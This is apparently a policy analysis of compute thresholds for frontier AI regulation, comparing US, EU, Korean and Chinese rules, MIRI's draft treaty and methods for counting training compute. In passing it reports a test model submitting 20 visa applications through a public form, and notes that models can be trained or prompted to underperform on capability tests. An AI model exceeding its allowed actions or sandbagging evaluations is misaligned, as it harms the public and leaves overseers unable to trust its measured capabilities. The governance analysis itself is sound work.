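Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that only a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP today, but analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. BIS planned its quarterly reporting system when almost no models exceeded that threshold. If Congress revived the rule with the same threshold, officials would have far more runs to follow.

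### Voluntary federal review

President Trump addressed frontier models again on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, which concentrates on hacking. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* explains that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, had 60 days to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattacks and set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". They also had to design a voluntary framework for developers to work with the government before release. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for government access in their release schedules. The order expressly disclaims any authority to create a licensing or permit system, according to Alston & Bird's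 *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

The classified tests answer the Center for Data Innovation's objection because they measure what a model can do, not how much compute went into it. But they can only take place after the developer has trained the model. Under the 2024 rule, officials could have learned of a training run up to six months before it began, whereas a developer that takes part in the new framework may give them a month before release. The framework may also miss models that developers never intend to release, such as the OpenAI prototype involved in the Hugging Face intrusion.

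Federal law does little to fill this gap. In September 2026 CNA reported that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly unless the behaviour leads to a data breach or some other recognised harm. The bills CNA described would require companies to report dangerous behaviour or take reasonable precautions, but it mentioned none that would require notice of a training run.

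The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a working group on advanced AI, has since told companies that reporting security incidents is a national security duty, not a voluntary step. The group has not specified how it will monitor compliance or what sanctions it might impose, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays an Axios report. The demand can cover models still in development. For example, Anthropic told the State Department that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form. However, officials would learn about such a model only after something had gone wrong.

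### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also uses a training compute threshold. Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, a level the government set by decree, and that meet conditions on how advanced they are and how serious their effects could be. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, prepare for safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. They may therefore have to begin assessing risks during training, but the article does not require them to tell the minister when a run will start.

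China's filing rules depend on whether a company offers a service to the public, regardless of how much compute it uses. Under Article 17 of the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The 2022 filing rules give providers ten working days after the service starts to submit details such as the type of algorithm, its area of use and a self-assessment.

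In practice, Chinese regulators also examine generative models before public launch, so a company may need something close to prior approval to release a model even though it did not have to report training it. Article 2 of the Interim Measures exempts organisations that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A Chinese laboratory could therefore train a model of any size for its own research without filing anything under these rules.

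## Setting the compute threshold

Laws and treaty proposals set the compute threshold between 10²² and 10²⁷ FLOP. A low threshold brings in many runs that pose little danger, and the authority may struggle to handle all the declarations. A high threshold is easier to administer but misses capable models trained with less compute. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) considers thresholds above, at and below the compute used in the largest runs of the time. Models above that level may have new capabilities that are hard to predict, while models at that level may already be dangerous. A threshold below it is the most cautious option but may burden developers unnecessarily.

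The harm done by a badly placed threshold depends on what happens when a developer crosses it. If the developer only has to send a short notice, an unnecessary notice wastes a few hours. If the developer needs permission, or is barred from training the model at all, a threshold that is too low can stop harmless research.

### Thresholds in law and in treaty proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sets the lowest thresholds in its draft of an example international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare this draft with other treaty proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Miotti and colleagues would regulate runs from 10²⁵ FLOP and ban them above 10²⁷, and Aguirre separately proposes the same two figures. The Miotti and Aguirre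 proposals both include approval by an authority before training.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Law or proposal | What it means for a run above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² | MIRI's draft agreement | Approval, after a declaration, with monitoring during the run |
| 10²³ | US Executive Order 14110, for models trained mainly on biological sequences (revoked) | Report |
| 10²³ | MIRI's draft agreement, for post-training | Ban |
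| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft agreement | Ban |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act (in force) | Report |
| 10²⁵ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Regulation, including approval |
| 10²⁵ | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban |
| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) and the rule proposed to replace its survey (never final) | Report |
| 10²⁶ | California (in force), New York and Illinois (from 2027) | Other duties, but no report of a planned run |
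| 10²⁶ | South Korea (in force) | Risk assessment, but no report of a planned run |
| 10²⁷ | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban |

None of the laws in the table requires approval for a run or forbids one.

### How many declarations each threshold would produce

Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute, publishes the most detailed public counts of AI models by training compute. It lists models above 10²⁵ FLOP by name, and its *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects how many notable models will pass higher thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) offers a separate forecast.

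| Threshold (FLOP) | Known models, spring to mid-2025 | Forecast total |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | At least 324 | No forecast in these sources |
| 10²⁵ | 33, plus 22 that Epoch AI could not rule out | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10²⁶ | 2, one of them a speculative estimate | 45 to 148 by the end of 2028; 61 to 528 by 2030 in Epoch AI's scenarios |

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2028. There were about 30 and 2 in April 2025, so the forecasts imply roughly 37 and 21 new models a year. An authority that covered every run would probably receive more declarations than this, because the forecasts count only released models and leave out abandoned runs and internal prototypes. A single country or the EU, however, would receive declarations only for runs within its jurisdiction.

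The counts are uncertain. When a developer publishes too little to calculate a model's compute directly, Epoch AI often estimates it from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute it knew, and the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. One of these models, Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, used 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the method estimated 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵.

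The list also stops at models from mid-2025. In September 2026, Epoch AI still named xAI's Grok 4, a 2025 model, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. No public compute estimates appear to exist for the leading 2026 models whose developers have not released the weights. The figures of 33 and 2 are therefore minimums, and a legislature choosing a threshold today cannot tell from public data which current models the threshold would cover.

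### The proposal to raise the EU threshold

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by Erben and colleagues for the Joint Research Centre, advised the EU to raise its threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. They want the threshold to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that regulators can examine each one properly. They argue that a threshold of 10²⁵ also captures older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecast of the number of models above 10²⁵ between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, so the regulators' workload was very hard to predict.

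Erben and colleagues accept that a higher threshold would miss some dangerous models, but point out that the European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold. The Act also ties the duty to notify to a model's capabilities, but in practice the Commission expects no notice from providers below the threshold unless it has designated their model. Officials would therefore probably have to find a dangerous model below the threshold themselves.

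A threshold of 10²⁶ would also have met the study's target only briefly. It would have covered two known models in mid-2025, and Epoch AI projected that it would cover about 10 by 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027. If training compute keeps growing four- to fivefold a year, the threshold would need to rise tenfold about every eighteen months to keep pace with the largest runs.

The staffing argument for a higher threshold is stronger for evaluations than for notices. The EU's basic notice is short, and 37 a year is fewer than one a week. Evaluating 37 models thoroughly would take far more staff. But the AI Act attaches both the notice and the heavier duties to the same threshold, so raising it to reduce the evaluation work would also remove the early warning for models below the new threshold. The European Commission (2025) said the Joint Research Centre's work with outside experts informed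 its guidelines, but it has not adopted the higher figure.

### Why MIRI would go much lower

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* proposes to ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which is less compute than some freely downloadable models took to train. It estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. A run at the limit would cost around a million dollars.

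MIRI argues that nobody knows how much computation it would take to train a superintelligence, or an AI that could automate AI research. Researchers can't work this out from scaling laws, which predict a model's loss, because they have no reliable way to convert loss into such capabilities. The predictions also hold only if algorithms and data quality stay the same, and both are improving quickly. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. It does not claim that models of this size are already dangerous in the sense that concerns it.

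The threshold also allows for algorithmic progress before the agreement takes effect. MIRI imagines this taking one to two years, and cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would by then produce a model as capable as one trained with 3 × 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP today, roughly the range of the two models above. Once in effect, the agreement would restrict research on new algorithms, which should make compute a steadier guide to capability than it is now.

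People could keep using existing models, including larger ones, and MIRI would allow exemptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles. Even so, a ban with a threshold this low would give up a great deal if the danger turned out to be much further away. MIRI acknowledges this and says it is not committed to these exact figures.

Enforcement is a more serious weakness. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, which are widely used Nvidia AI chips, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same speed they would pass 10²² FLOP, the level that requires approval, in about a week, and MIRI concedes that inspectors probably could not reliably monitor clusters this small. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. A hidden site with 1,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit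 of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days. MIRI considered ease of monitoring when it set its thresholds but deliberately gave it little weight.

MIRI's reasoning supports a low threshold for a ban, where a single missed run could defeat the purpose. It gives much less support to one for notices. At 10²³ FLOP, an authority would already have had to track hundreds of models in 2025, most of them far behind the leading ones.

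### When compute stops tracking capability

Erben and colleagues want the threshold to follow the largest runs, which are growing. MIRI wants it to stay below the compute needed to reach a dangerous level of capability, and that amount falls every year. If a legislature set a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, two years later it would have to lower it to about 1.1 × 10²⁵ to catch models of the same capability, using MIRI's rate of a threefold fall each year, or raise it to about 2 × 10²⁷ to keep the same distance from the largest runs, assuming they grow 4.5 times a year. The legislature therefore has to decide whether to track capability or the largest runs before it chooses a number.

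Even the leading developers do not always use more compute to train a better model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Epoch AI believes OpenAI used less pre-training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that continuing the earlier growth in compute would have required a run of 10²⁷ FLOP and used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. Researchers had meanwhile found that post-training could improve a model's reasoning at a small fraction of the cost.

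Epoch AI roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 was trained with 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-4.5 fell below 10²⁶, and GPT-5 may have too, unless its post-training was very large. A threshold of 10²⁶ could then have missed GPT-5, OpenAI's new flagship model in 2025, but covered xAI's older Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates at 4.6 × 10²⁶. The present EU threshold would probably have covered all three models. This seems the best reason not to raise it, at least for notices.

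The break in the trend may be temporary. The publication *Transformer* attributes it partly to a shortage of chips and reports that the cost of post-training is catching up with that of pre-training. A threshold that counts both would then regain some of its value. Josh You did not expect a new pre-training run of 10²⁷ FLOP before 2027.

Counting every stage of training would still leave out the computation a model uses when it answers questions. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that existing thresholds ignore this computation, and suggests that a capability requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model can reason at length or produce many answers and choose among them. Erben and colleagues consider this computation outside the scope of a threshold for developers, since it happens downstream. Excluding it is reasonable for a notice before training, when the developer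 may not know how customers will use the model, but it means a smaller declared run does not necessarily produce a less capable system.

### Other triggers

Erben and colleagues consider a threshold that moves with the largest known run, set at a tenth of its compute. Before Grok-3 appeared, the largest estimate on Epoch AI's list was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which gives a threshold of 5 × 10²⁴. Grok-3 would have raised the threshold to 4.6 × 10²⁵, so a company planning a run of 3 × 10²⁵ would no longer have been covered. Leading developers could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose, and with so few public estimates for 2026, an authority would have trouble identifying the largest run.

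A ranking has a similar problem. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* (2025) defines frontier models as those in the top 10 by training compute when released. This works for a database, but a developer cannot know before training where its model will rank. Erben and colleagues lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body, and also suggest formal reviews twice a year. They would have regulators publish the expected range of future thresholds so that developers can plan. Updating thresholds this way is slower than using an automatic formula, but the thresholds are much easier to comply with.

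The American state laws use annual revenue to decide which developers have the heaviest duties. Revenue indicates who can afford to comply, but it provides little information about the next model. The cost of the training run is more relevant. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts that SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models that both used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. Erben and colleagues equate 10²⁵ FLOP with about $7 million, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $70 million and fall outside the bill. At that price, the effective threshold would have been about 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would also have risen by about a third each year as computation became cheaper, without any decision by the legislature. Companies can also dispute whether staff and failed experiments count as training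 costs, unless the law specifies this.

Capability test results come closest to what regulators care about, but they don't exist before the training run. They are therefore more useful for deciding what a developer must do after training than for deciding who must give notice. Results also vary with how testers phrase the questions, and a developer can train or prompt a model to underperform, though combining many benchmarks makes the result harder to manipulate.

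When a law combines compute with other triggers, its reach depends on whether a developer must meet all the conditions or only one. SB 1047 required both high compute and high cost, which would have exempted some developers. The EU rules apply to a model that either uses high compute or is designated by the Commission, which brings more models in. For an advance notice, compute still seems the best starting point, because the developer can estimate it before training. A legislature could keep a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for a short notice and require full evaluations only above 10²⁶, or when early tests show unusual ability. Unusually efficient models would still fall below the notice threshold, so the authority would need the power to demand an evaluation if it learned of such a model some other way.

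## Deciding where one training run begins and ends

A law with a compute threshold also has to define which computation a developer must count toward the threshold. For example, a developer might build a model in four stages. It first uses an older model to write synthetic training data, which it keeps private. It then pre-trains the new model, improves it with reinforcement learning and fine-tunes it for customers.

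| Stage | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Generating synthetic data | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| Pre-training | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| Reinforcement learning | 3 × 10²⁵ |
| Fine-tuning | 5 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |

No single stage reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, so if each stage counted as a separate run, the developer would not have to declare any of them under a threshold of that size. It could also stop pre-training halfway, save the parameters in a file called a checkpoint, and continue from there the next day as a new run. It could stay below any threshold by dividing the work finely enough, and still end up with the same model.

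### Three possible units

The narrowest unit is a single job on a cluster, meaning one program that starts, runs and stops. Data-centre operators can log jobs, so an authority could get the records from someone other than the developer. But developers stop and restart jobs for ordinary reasons, such as a broken chip, and the logs do not show which jobs trained the same model. This unit therefore makes it easiest for a developer to avoid reporting by splitting a training run into several jobs.

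If a reporting threshold applies to a model's cumulative training compute, which covers every stage of its training, a developer can't avoid it by splitting the work into separate runs. The total is also a better guide to what the model can do than the compute used in any single run. However, this measure leaves out computation that doesn't contribute to a finished model, and someone has to decide when an updated model counts as a new one. A developer could also train ten separate models with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP each without crossing a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

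An authority could instead count all the compute a developer spends on training in a quarter or a year. This would catch the ten models, along with failed runs and secret prototypes, and nobody would have to define a model. But the total could be the same whether the developer had trained ten modest models or one enormous one, and a run that straddled two periods could fall below the threshold in both. The developer would also have to separate the compute used for training from the compute used to serve customers, which is difficult when reinforcement learning requires the model to produce many answers. A periodic total is probably more useful for checking other declarations than for triggering them.

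### What the European Commission counts

The European Commission uses the model as its unit. Under its guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, and any later development by the provider or on its behalf, before or after release, is part of the same model. The Commission chose this broad definition because developers compress models, merge them and train them on each other's outputs, which makes it hard to separate one model from the next.

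The provider must count all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, generating private synthetic data, and training any older parameters built into the model. The total can therefore include work done before the model's lifecycle officially began. The provider can leave out evaluations, red-teaming, and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. It can also leave out research that contributed only through what its staff learned. The Commission expects to revise these exclusions as technology changes.

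### The Joint Research Centre study

Erben and colleagues also count compute by default but draw a narrower boundary. A developer has to answer two questions about any computation:

1. Does it directly update the parameters of the final model?
2. Does it create training inputs that depend on the current state of that model?

If either answer is yes, the compute counts toward the total. The total excludes compute used to prepare data, generate reusable synthetic data, train the models that generate it, and run experiments that the developer later discards. Erben and colleagues would not exempt safety training, because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable.

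The proposal includes an exception for minor techniques that together use less than 20 per cent of the total compute. The developer can certify that they fall below this threshold instead of tracking each one, unless the authority asks for details. The threshold is 20 per cent because two standard methods of estimating the same run's compute differ by roughly that much, even after averaging.

The exception saves paperwork but can leave out small training stages that have large effects. The study cites a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 per cent after extra training that used about 2 per cent of the original compute. The authority can ask for details, but that helps only if it already suspects that a small stage had a large effect.

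### Two American definitions

California's SB 53 requires companies to add a model's stages together. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the enacted text, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The quarterly reporting rule that BIS proposed in 2024, as published in the Federal Register, did not specify whether companies should combine these stages.

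For the imaginary model, SB 53 would give a total of 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, because its list does not mention synthetic data. The rule proposed by Erben and colleagues gives the same figure, assuming the data are reusable. The BIS proposal would have given either 9.5 × 10²⁵ or, if each stage counted as a separate run, 6 × 10²⁵ for the largest stage. The Commission's method gives 1.1 × 10²⁶, so if all four used a threshold of 10²⁶, the model would exceed it only under that method.

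From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. These are good tests for any definition of a run, but they sometimes conflict. For example, only the developer knows how much compute went into private synthetic data, so counting that compute makes the total more complete but harder to verify.

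### Hard cases

The table shows how the Commission's guidelines would apply to the cases most likely to cause disputes. The guidelines do not discuss restarts or training on several sites in detail, so the answers for those cases follow from the guidelines' general rules.

| Case | Does the compute count? | Towards whose total? | Is a new notice due? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed run, restarted from scratch | No | Nobody's | No |
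| Run resumed from a checkpoint | Yes, for the work saved in the checkpoint | The same model's | No |
| Small experiments | No, if they only teach the staff something | Nobody's | No |
| Private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | That of the model trained on it | Only if it takes that model past the threshold |
| Distillation | Yes for training the new model, no for training its teacher | The new model's | Only if the new model passes the threshold |
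| Merged models | Yes | The merged model's | If it is a new model and passes the threshold |
| Fine-tuning by another company | Yes, if it exceeds a third of the original compute | The second company's | Yes, if the original model has systemic risk |
| Continuous training | Yes | The same model's | Only when it first passes the threshold |
| Training on several sites | Yes, at every site | The same model's | No, one notice covers them all |

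#### Failed runs and experiments

Leaving out failed runs makes sense for estimating a model's capabilities, but it makes declarations harder to check. Suppose the imaginary developer abandoned its first attempt at pre-training after 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and restarted from scratch. The model's total would still be 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, although the developer had used 1.5 × 10²⁶. An inspector comparing the declaration with the chips' records would find more than a quarter of the computation unexplained. The developer should therefore list the failed run separately from the model's total.

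The exclusion for experiments is also open to abuse. A developer might describe a large run as an experiment, keep the parameters and build on them later. The Commission's rules cover this, because the earlier compute counts once the developer uses those parameters in a new model. They do not cover a very large experiment that leads to no product. The BIS proposal would have covered such an experiment if it used more than 10²⁶ operations, whatever happened to the model afterwards.

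#### Synthetic data

The Commission disagrees most clearly with Erben and colleagues about synthetic data. The Commission counts the computation used to generate any synthetic data that the public cannot access. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100, because it needed them all to find those ten.

Erben and colleagues would count training on synthetic data but not generating it, since a developer can reuse the same data for other models, much as it can reuse text written by people. They also note that an auditor may be unable to identify synthetic data in a dataset or work out which model generated it. But they acknowledge that the AI Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

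Their rule does count the computation used to generate data that depend on the model's current state. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for a good move, but only about 10¹¹ FLOP to train on that move. Leaving out the search would miss more than 99 per cent of the computation. Both sets of rules would count the search because it relied on the program's current state.

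The Commission's approach seems better for advance notices, since a developer that plans to generate its own data can estimate the compute this will take. It is less practical when the developer buys the data, because the seller may not disclose how many samples it threw away. The approach also lets developers reduce their compute totals by publishing the data, though competitors could then use it too.

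#### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, usually larger model, the teacher. Erben and colleagues count the compute the teacher uses to produce outputs for the student, and the Commission's general rule probably requires the same. Both leave out the compute used to train the teacher.

If a company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and distils it into a student with another 8 × 10²⁴, the student's total is below the EU threshold of 10²⁵, even though the student may owe much of its ability to the teacher. If the company sells only the student, it might not have to declare the teacher either, because the AI Act probably doesn't require notice of a model that the company never intends to place on the EU market. The Commission could argue that the two are versions of the same model, since it names distillation among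 the techniques that blur the boundaries between models, but its guidelines don't settle the question. An advance notification rule that applied to internal models would avoid the problem because it would cover the teacher.

#### Merged models

When a developer combines the parameters of several models into one, the Commission counts the compute used to train all of those parameters. If two specialised models share a base that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and each took 10²⁵ more, Erben and colleagues would count the base once, for a total of 8 × 10²⁵. That seems right, since the developer trained the base only once.

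When a developer uses models as components of a larger "mixture-of-experts" model, which activates only some of its parts for each task, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest single contribution, because combining models does not necessarily create new abilities. Ten such models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each would count as 10²⁵ in total, compared with 10²⁶ under the Commission's rule. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could use their method to hide compute by combining a large model with many slightly smaller ones. They know of no evidence that this happens, but it seems unwise to give developers the option.

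#### Fine-tuning by another company

Companies often adapt models that somebody else trained, usually with small changes. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission. Its other duties cover only the modification. The one-third figure is an indicative threshold for the underlying test, which is whether the company significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

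A company modifying the imaginary model would therefore become a provider if it used more than about 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the modification. If it neither knew nor could estimate the original compute, the limit would fall to a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So when a developer keeps its compute secret, customers who modify its model can become providers after using less than a tenth as much compute. For models without systemic risk, the fallback limit is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP.

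The Commission chose a relative limit because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. California's vetoed SB 1047 used a fixed limit, which would have covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, according to a California State Assembly analysis. For an original model of 10²⁷ FLOP, the Commission's limit would be 3.3 × 10²⁶, about eleven times SB 1047's. A fixed limit is easier to apply when the original compute is secret, and it does not exempt larger modifications as models grow.

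The one-third rule can also leave nobody responsible for giving notice. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ is above the EU threshold. But the second company used less than a third of the original compute, and the first does not have to count work that another company did independently. Neither would have to give notice unless the Commission decided that the second company had changed the model significantly.

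SB 53 may have a similar gap, because a company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. Both laws could close the gap by requiring the second company to notify when it knows its own work takes the combined total past the threshold.

Customers can also fine-tune a model through its developer's online service without possessing the parameters. The Commission would decide case by case who had modified the model, and considers control of the parameters an important factor. The original developer could therefore be responsible for training that its customer requested.

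#### Continuous training

If a provider updates a model almost continuously, the EU rules treat it as one model whose total training compute keeps growing. Once the provider has notified the Commission that the total will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, the guidelines do not clearly require another notice, however much training follows. The provider has to keep its documentation up to date, but the AI Office may not see the changes unless it asks for them.

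SB 53 requires a developer to publish a new report when it deploys a "substantially modified" version of a frontier model, which is after the additional training has taken place. Large developers must explain in their safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, so they have some control over when a new report is required. Erben and colleagues recommend further submissions when training ends and when the model is final, but they acknowledge that continuous training makes both moments hard to identify.

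#### Training on several sites

A developer can spread a run across several data centres that exchange updates to the model's parameters. If the imaginary developer divided its pre-training equally between three sites, each would perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An authority that examined each site separately might see three medium-sized runs, but the developer knows they belong to one model. The developer should therefore have to declare the run, giving its total compute and listing every site.

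The BIS proposal defined a cluster partly by the speed of the network between its machines, so distant sites could have counted as separate clusters. Its definition of a run had no such condition, so dividing the work between sites would not have changed the size of the run. If the sites are in different countries, each authority needs the total for the whole run, or they may all conclude that it is too small to report. When several organisations train a model together, someone has to file for the group. For models that a consortium places on the EU market, the Commission usually regards the coordinator as the provider.

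### Post-training as a separate event

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face intrusion shows why an authority might want separate notice of a large post-training run. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported on 18 August that the largest planned reinforcement-learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs and evaluations continued.

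OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company held back some larger runs for future versions of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, while it set stricter safety and security requirements for the training environment. It restarted the large run on 28 August, six days before it began releasing Astra. OpenAI already considered Astra the product of its largest-ever training run, which used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

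The reinforcement-learning run was thus a separate event with its own start date and security requirements, and OpenAI considered it risky enough to delay. But if the future versions build on the same pre-training run as Astra, the EU rules would treat them as the same model, and an earlier notice for Astra would probably have been enough. The BIS proposal would have covered the run on its own only if it used more than 10²⁶ operations. OpenAI does not appear to have published the run's size in FLOP, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have exceeded that threshold.

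A better rule would use cumulative compute to decide which models to cover, then require a further notice before any large post-training run on a covered model. MIRI's draft treaty already sets a separate, lower threshold for post-training. If a national authority set that threshold at 10²⁵ FLOP, the imaginary developer would have to give notice again before its reinforcement learning (3 × 10²⁵ FLOP) but not before its fine-tuning (5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). The authority should count all post-training since the last notice toward the threshold. Otherwise the developer could split its reinforcement learning into six runs of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and not have to give notice of any of them.

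## Calculating the compute figure

Once a developer knows which stages to count, it can calculate their compute either from the chips and how long they ran or from the size of the model and the amount of data. The annex to the European Commission's guidelines describes both methods.

### Counting from the chips

The hardware method multiplies four numbers:

C = N × H × L × U

C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of chips and H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s. L is the time the chips were in use, in seconds. U is utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieved over that time.

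Suppose a developer plans to pre-train a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about the same as an Nvidia H100 working with 16-bit numbers, and the developer expects 40 per cent utilisation. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the compute is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The run takes 216 million chip-hours. The annex to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the Joint Research Centre study by Erben and colleagues, gives the running time in hours, so anyone using its version of the formula has to multiply the hours by 3,600 to get seconds.

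Chips fall short of their peak speed because they wait for data from memory or from other chips, and because some calculations cannot start until others finish. Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60 per cent, while Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs spread over many chips. Epoch AI's range puts the compute for the 100,000-chip run between 2.3 × 10²⁶ and 3.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer can measure its own utilisation, but outsiders usually have to guess it. Epoch AI has utilisation estimates for only 22 models in its dataset.

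### Counting from the model

The parameter method needs no information about the chips:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, the words or fragments of words that the model reads.

The 6 is the number of operations per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model makes its prediction by multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total, which takes 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the training algorithm works out how to correct the error by calculating how it depends on each layer's parameters and on each layer's input. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so together they add 4 FLOP. Changing the parameters adds little, because developers usually do it once for a large batch of tokens.

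If the model in the 100,000-chip run has 2 trillion parameters and reads 26 trillion tokens, the parameter method gives the same result as the hardware method:

6 × (2 × 10¹²) × (26 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

The developer also plans post-training equal to 20 per cent of pre-training, or about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That brings the total to about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The formula suits dense transformers, the standard type of language model, in which every parameter helps to process every token. It underestimates compute for some image models, which apply the same parameters to many parts of a picture. It also omits part of the work of attention, the mechanism that relates tokens to one another, and this work grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP from the simple formula with 4.06 × 10²⁵ from a detailed calculation, a difference of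 about 6 per cent. Only about 5 per cent of that model's training used very long texts. Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed formula if most of the training uses texts longer than 100,000 tokens.

The European Commission tries to exclude such cases by limiting the formula to models whose parameter count is much larger than the number of input tokens divided by 12. For an input of 120,000 tokens, that means many more than 10,000 parameters, which every modern language model has. The Commission may have meant to compare the input's length with the width of the model's layers. As written, a model can pass the test even when long texts have made the provider's estimate too low.

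### How errors in the inputs change the result

Both methods only multiply their inputs, so doubling an input by mistake doubles the result. The table shows how some likely mistakes would change the figure for the 100,000-chip run. All rows except the last give pre-training compute.

| Mistake | Reported FLOP | Correct FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Using the chips' 8-bit peak speed for a run with 16-bit numbers | 6.2 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
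| Counting all 20 trillion parameters of a sparse model that uses 2 trillion at a time | 3.1 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Applying 40 per cent utilisation to all 90 days when the chips were idle for 10 of them | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.8 × 10²⁶ |
| Counting 13 trillion tokens once when the model read them twice | 1.6 × 10²⁶ | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Leaving out the generation of answers in reinforcement learning | 5.0 × 10²⁵ | 6.2 × 10²⁵ |

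#### Number format

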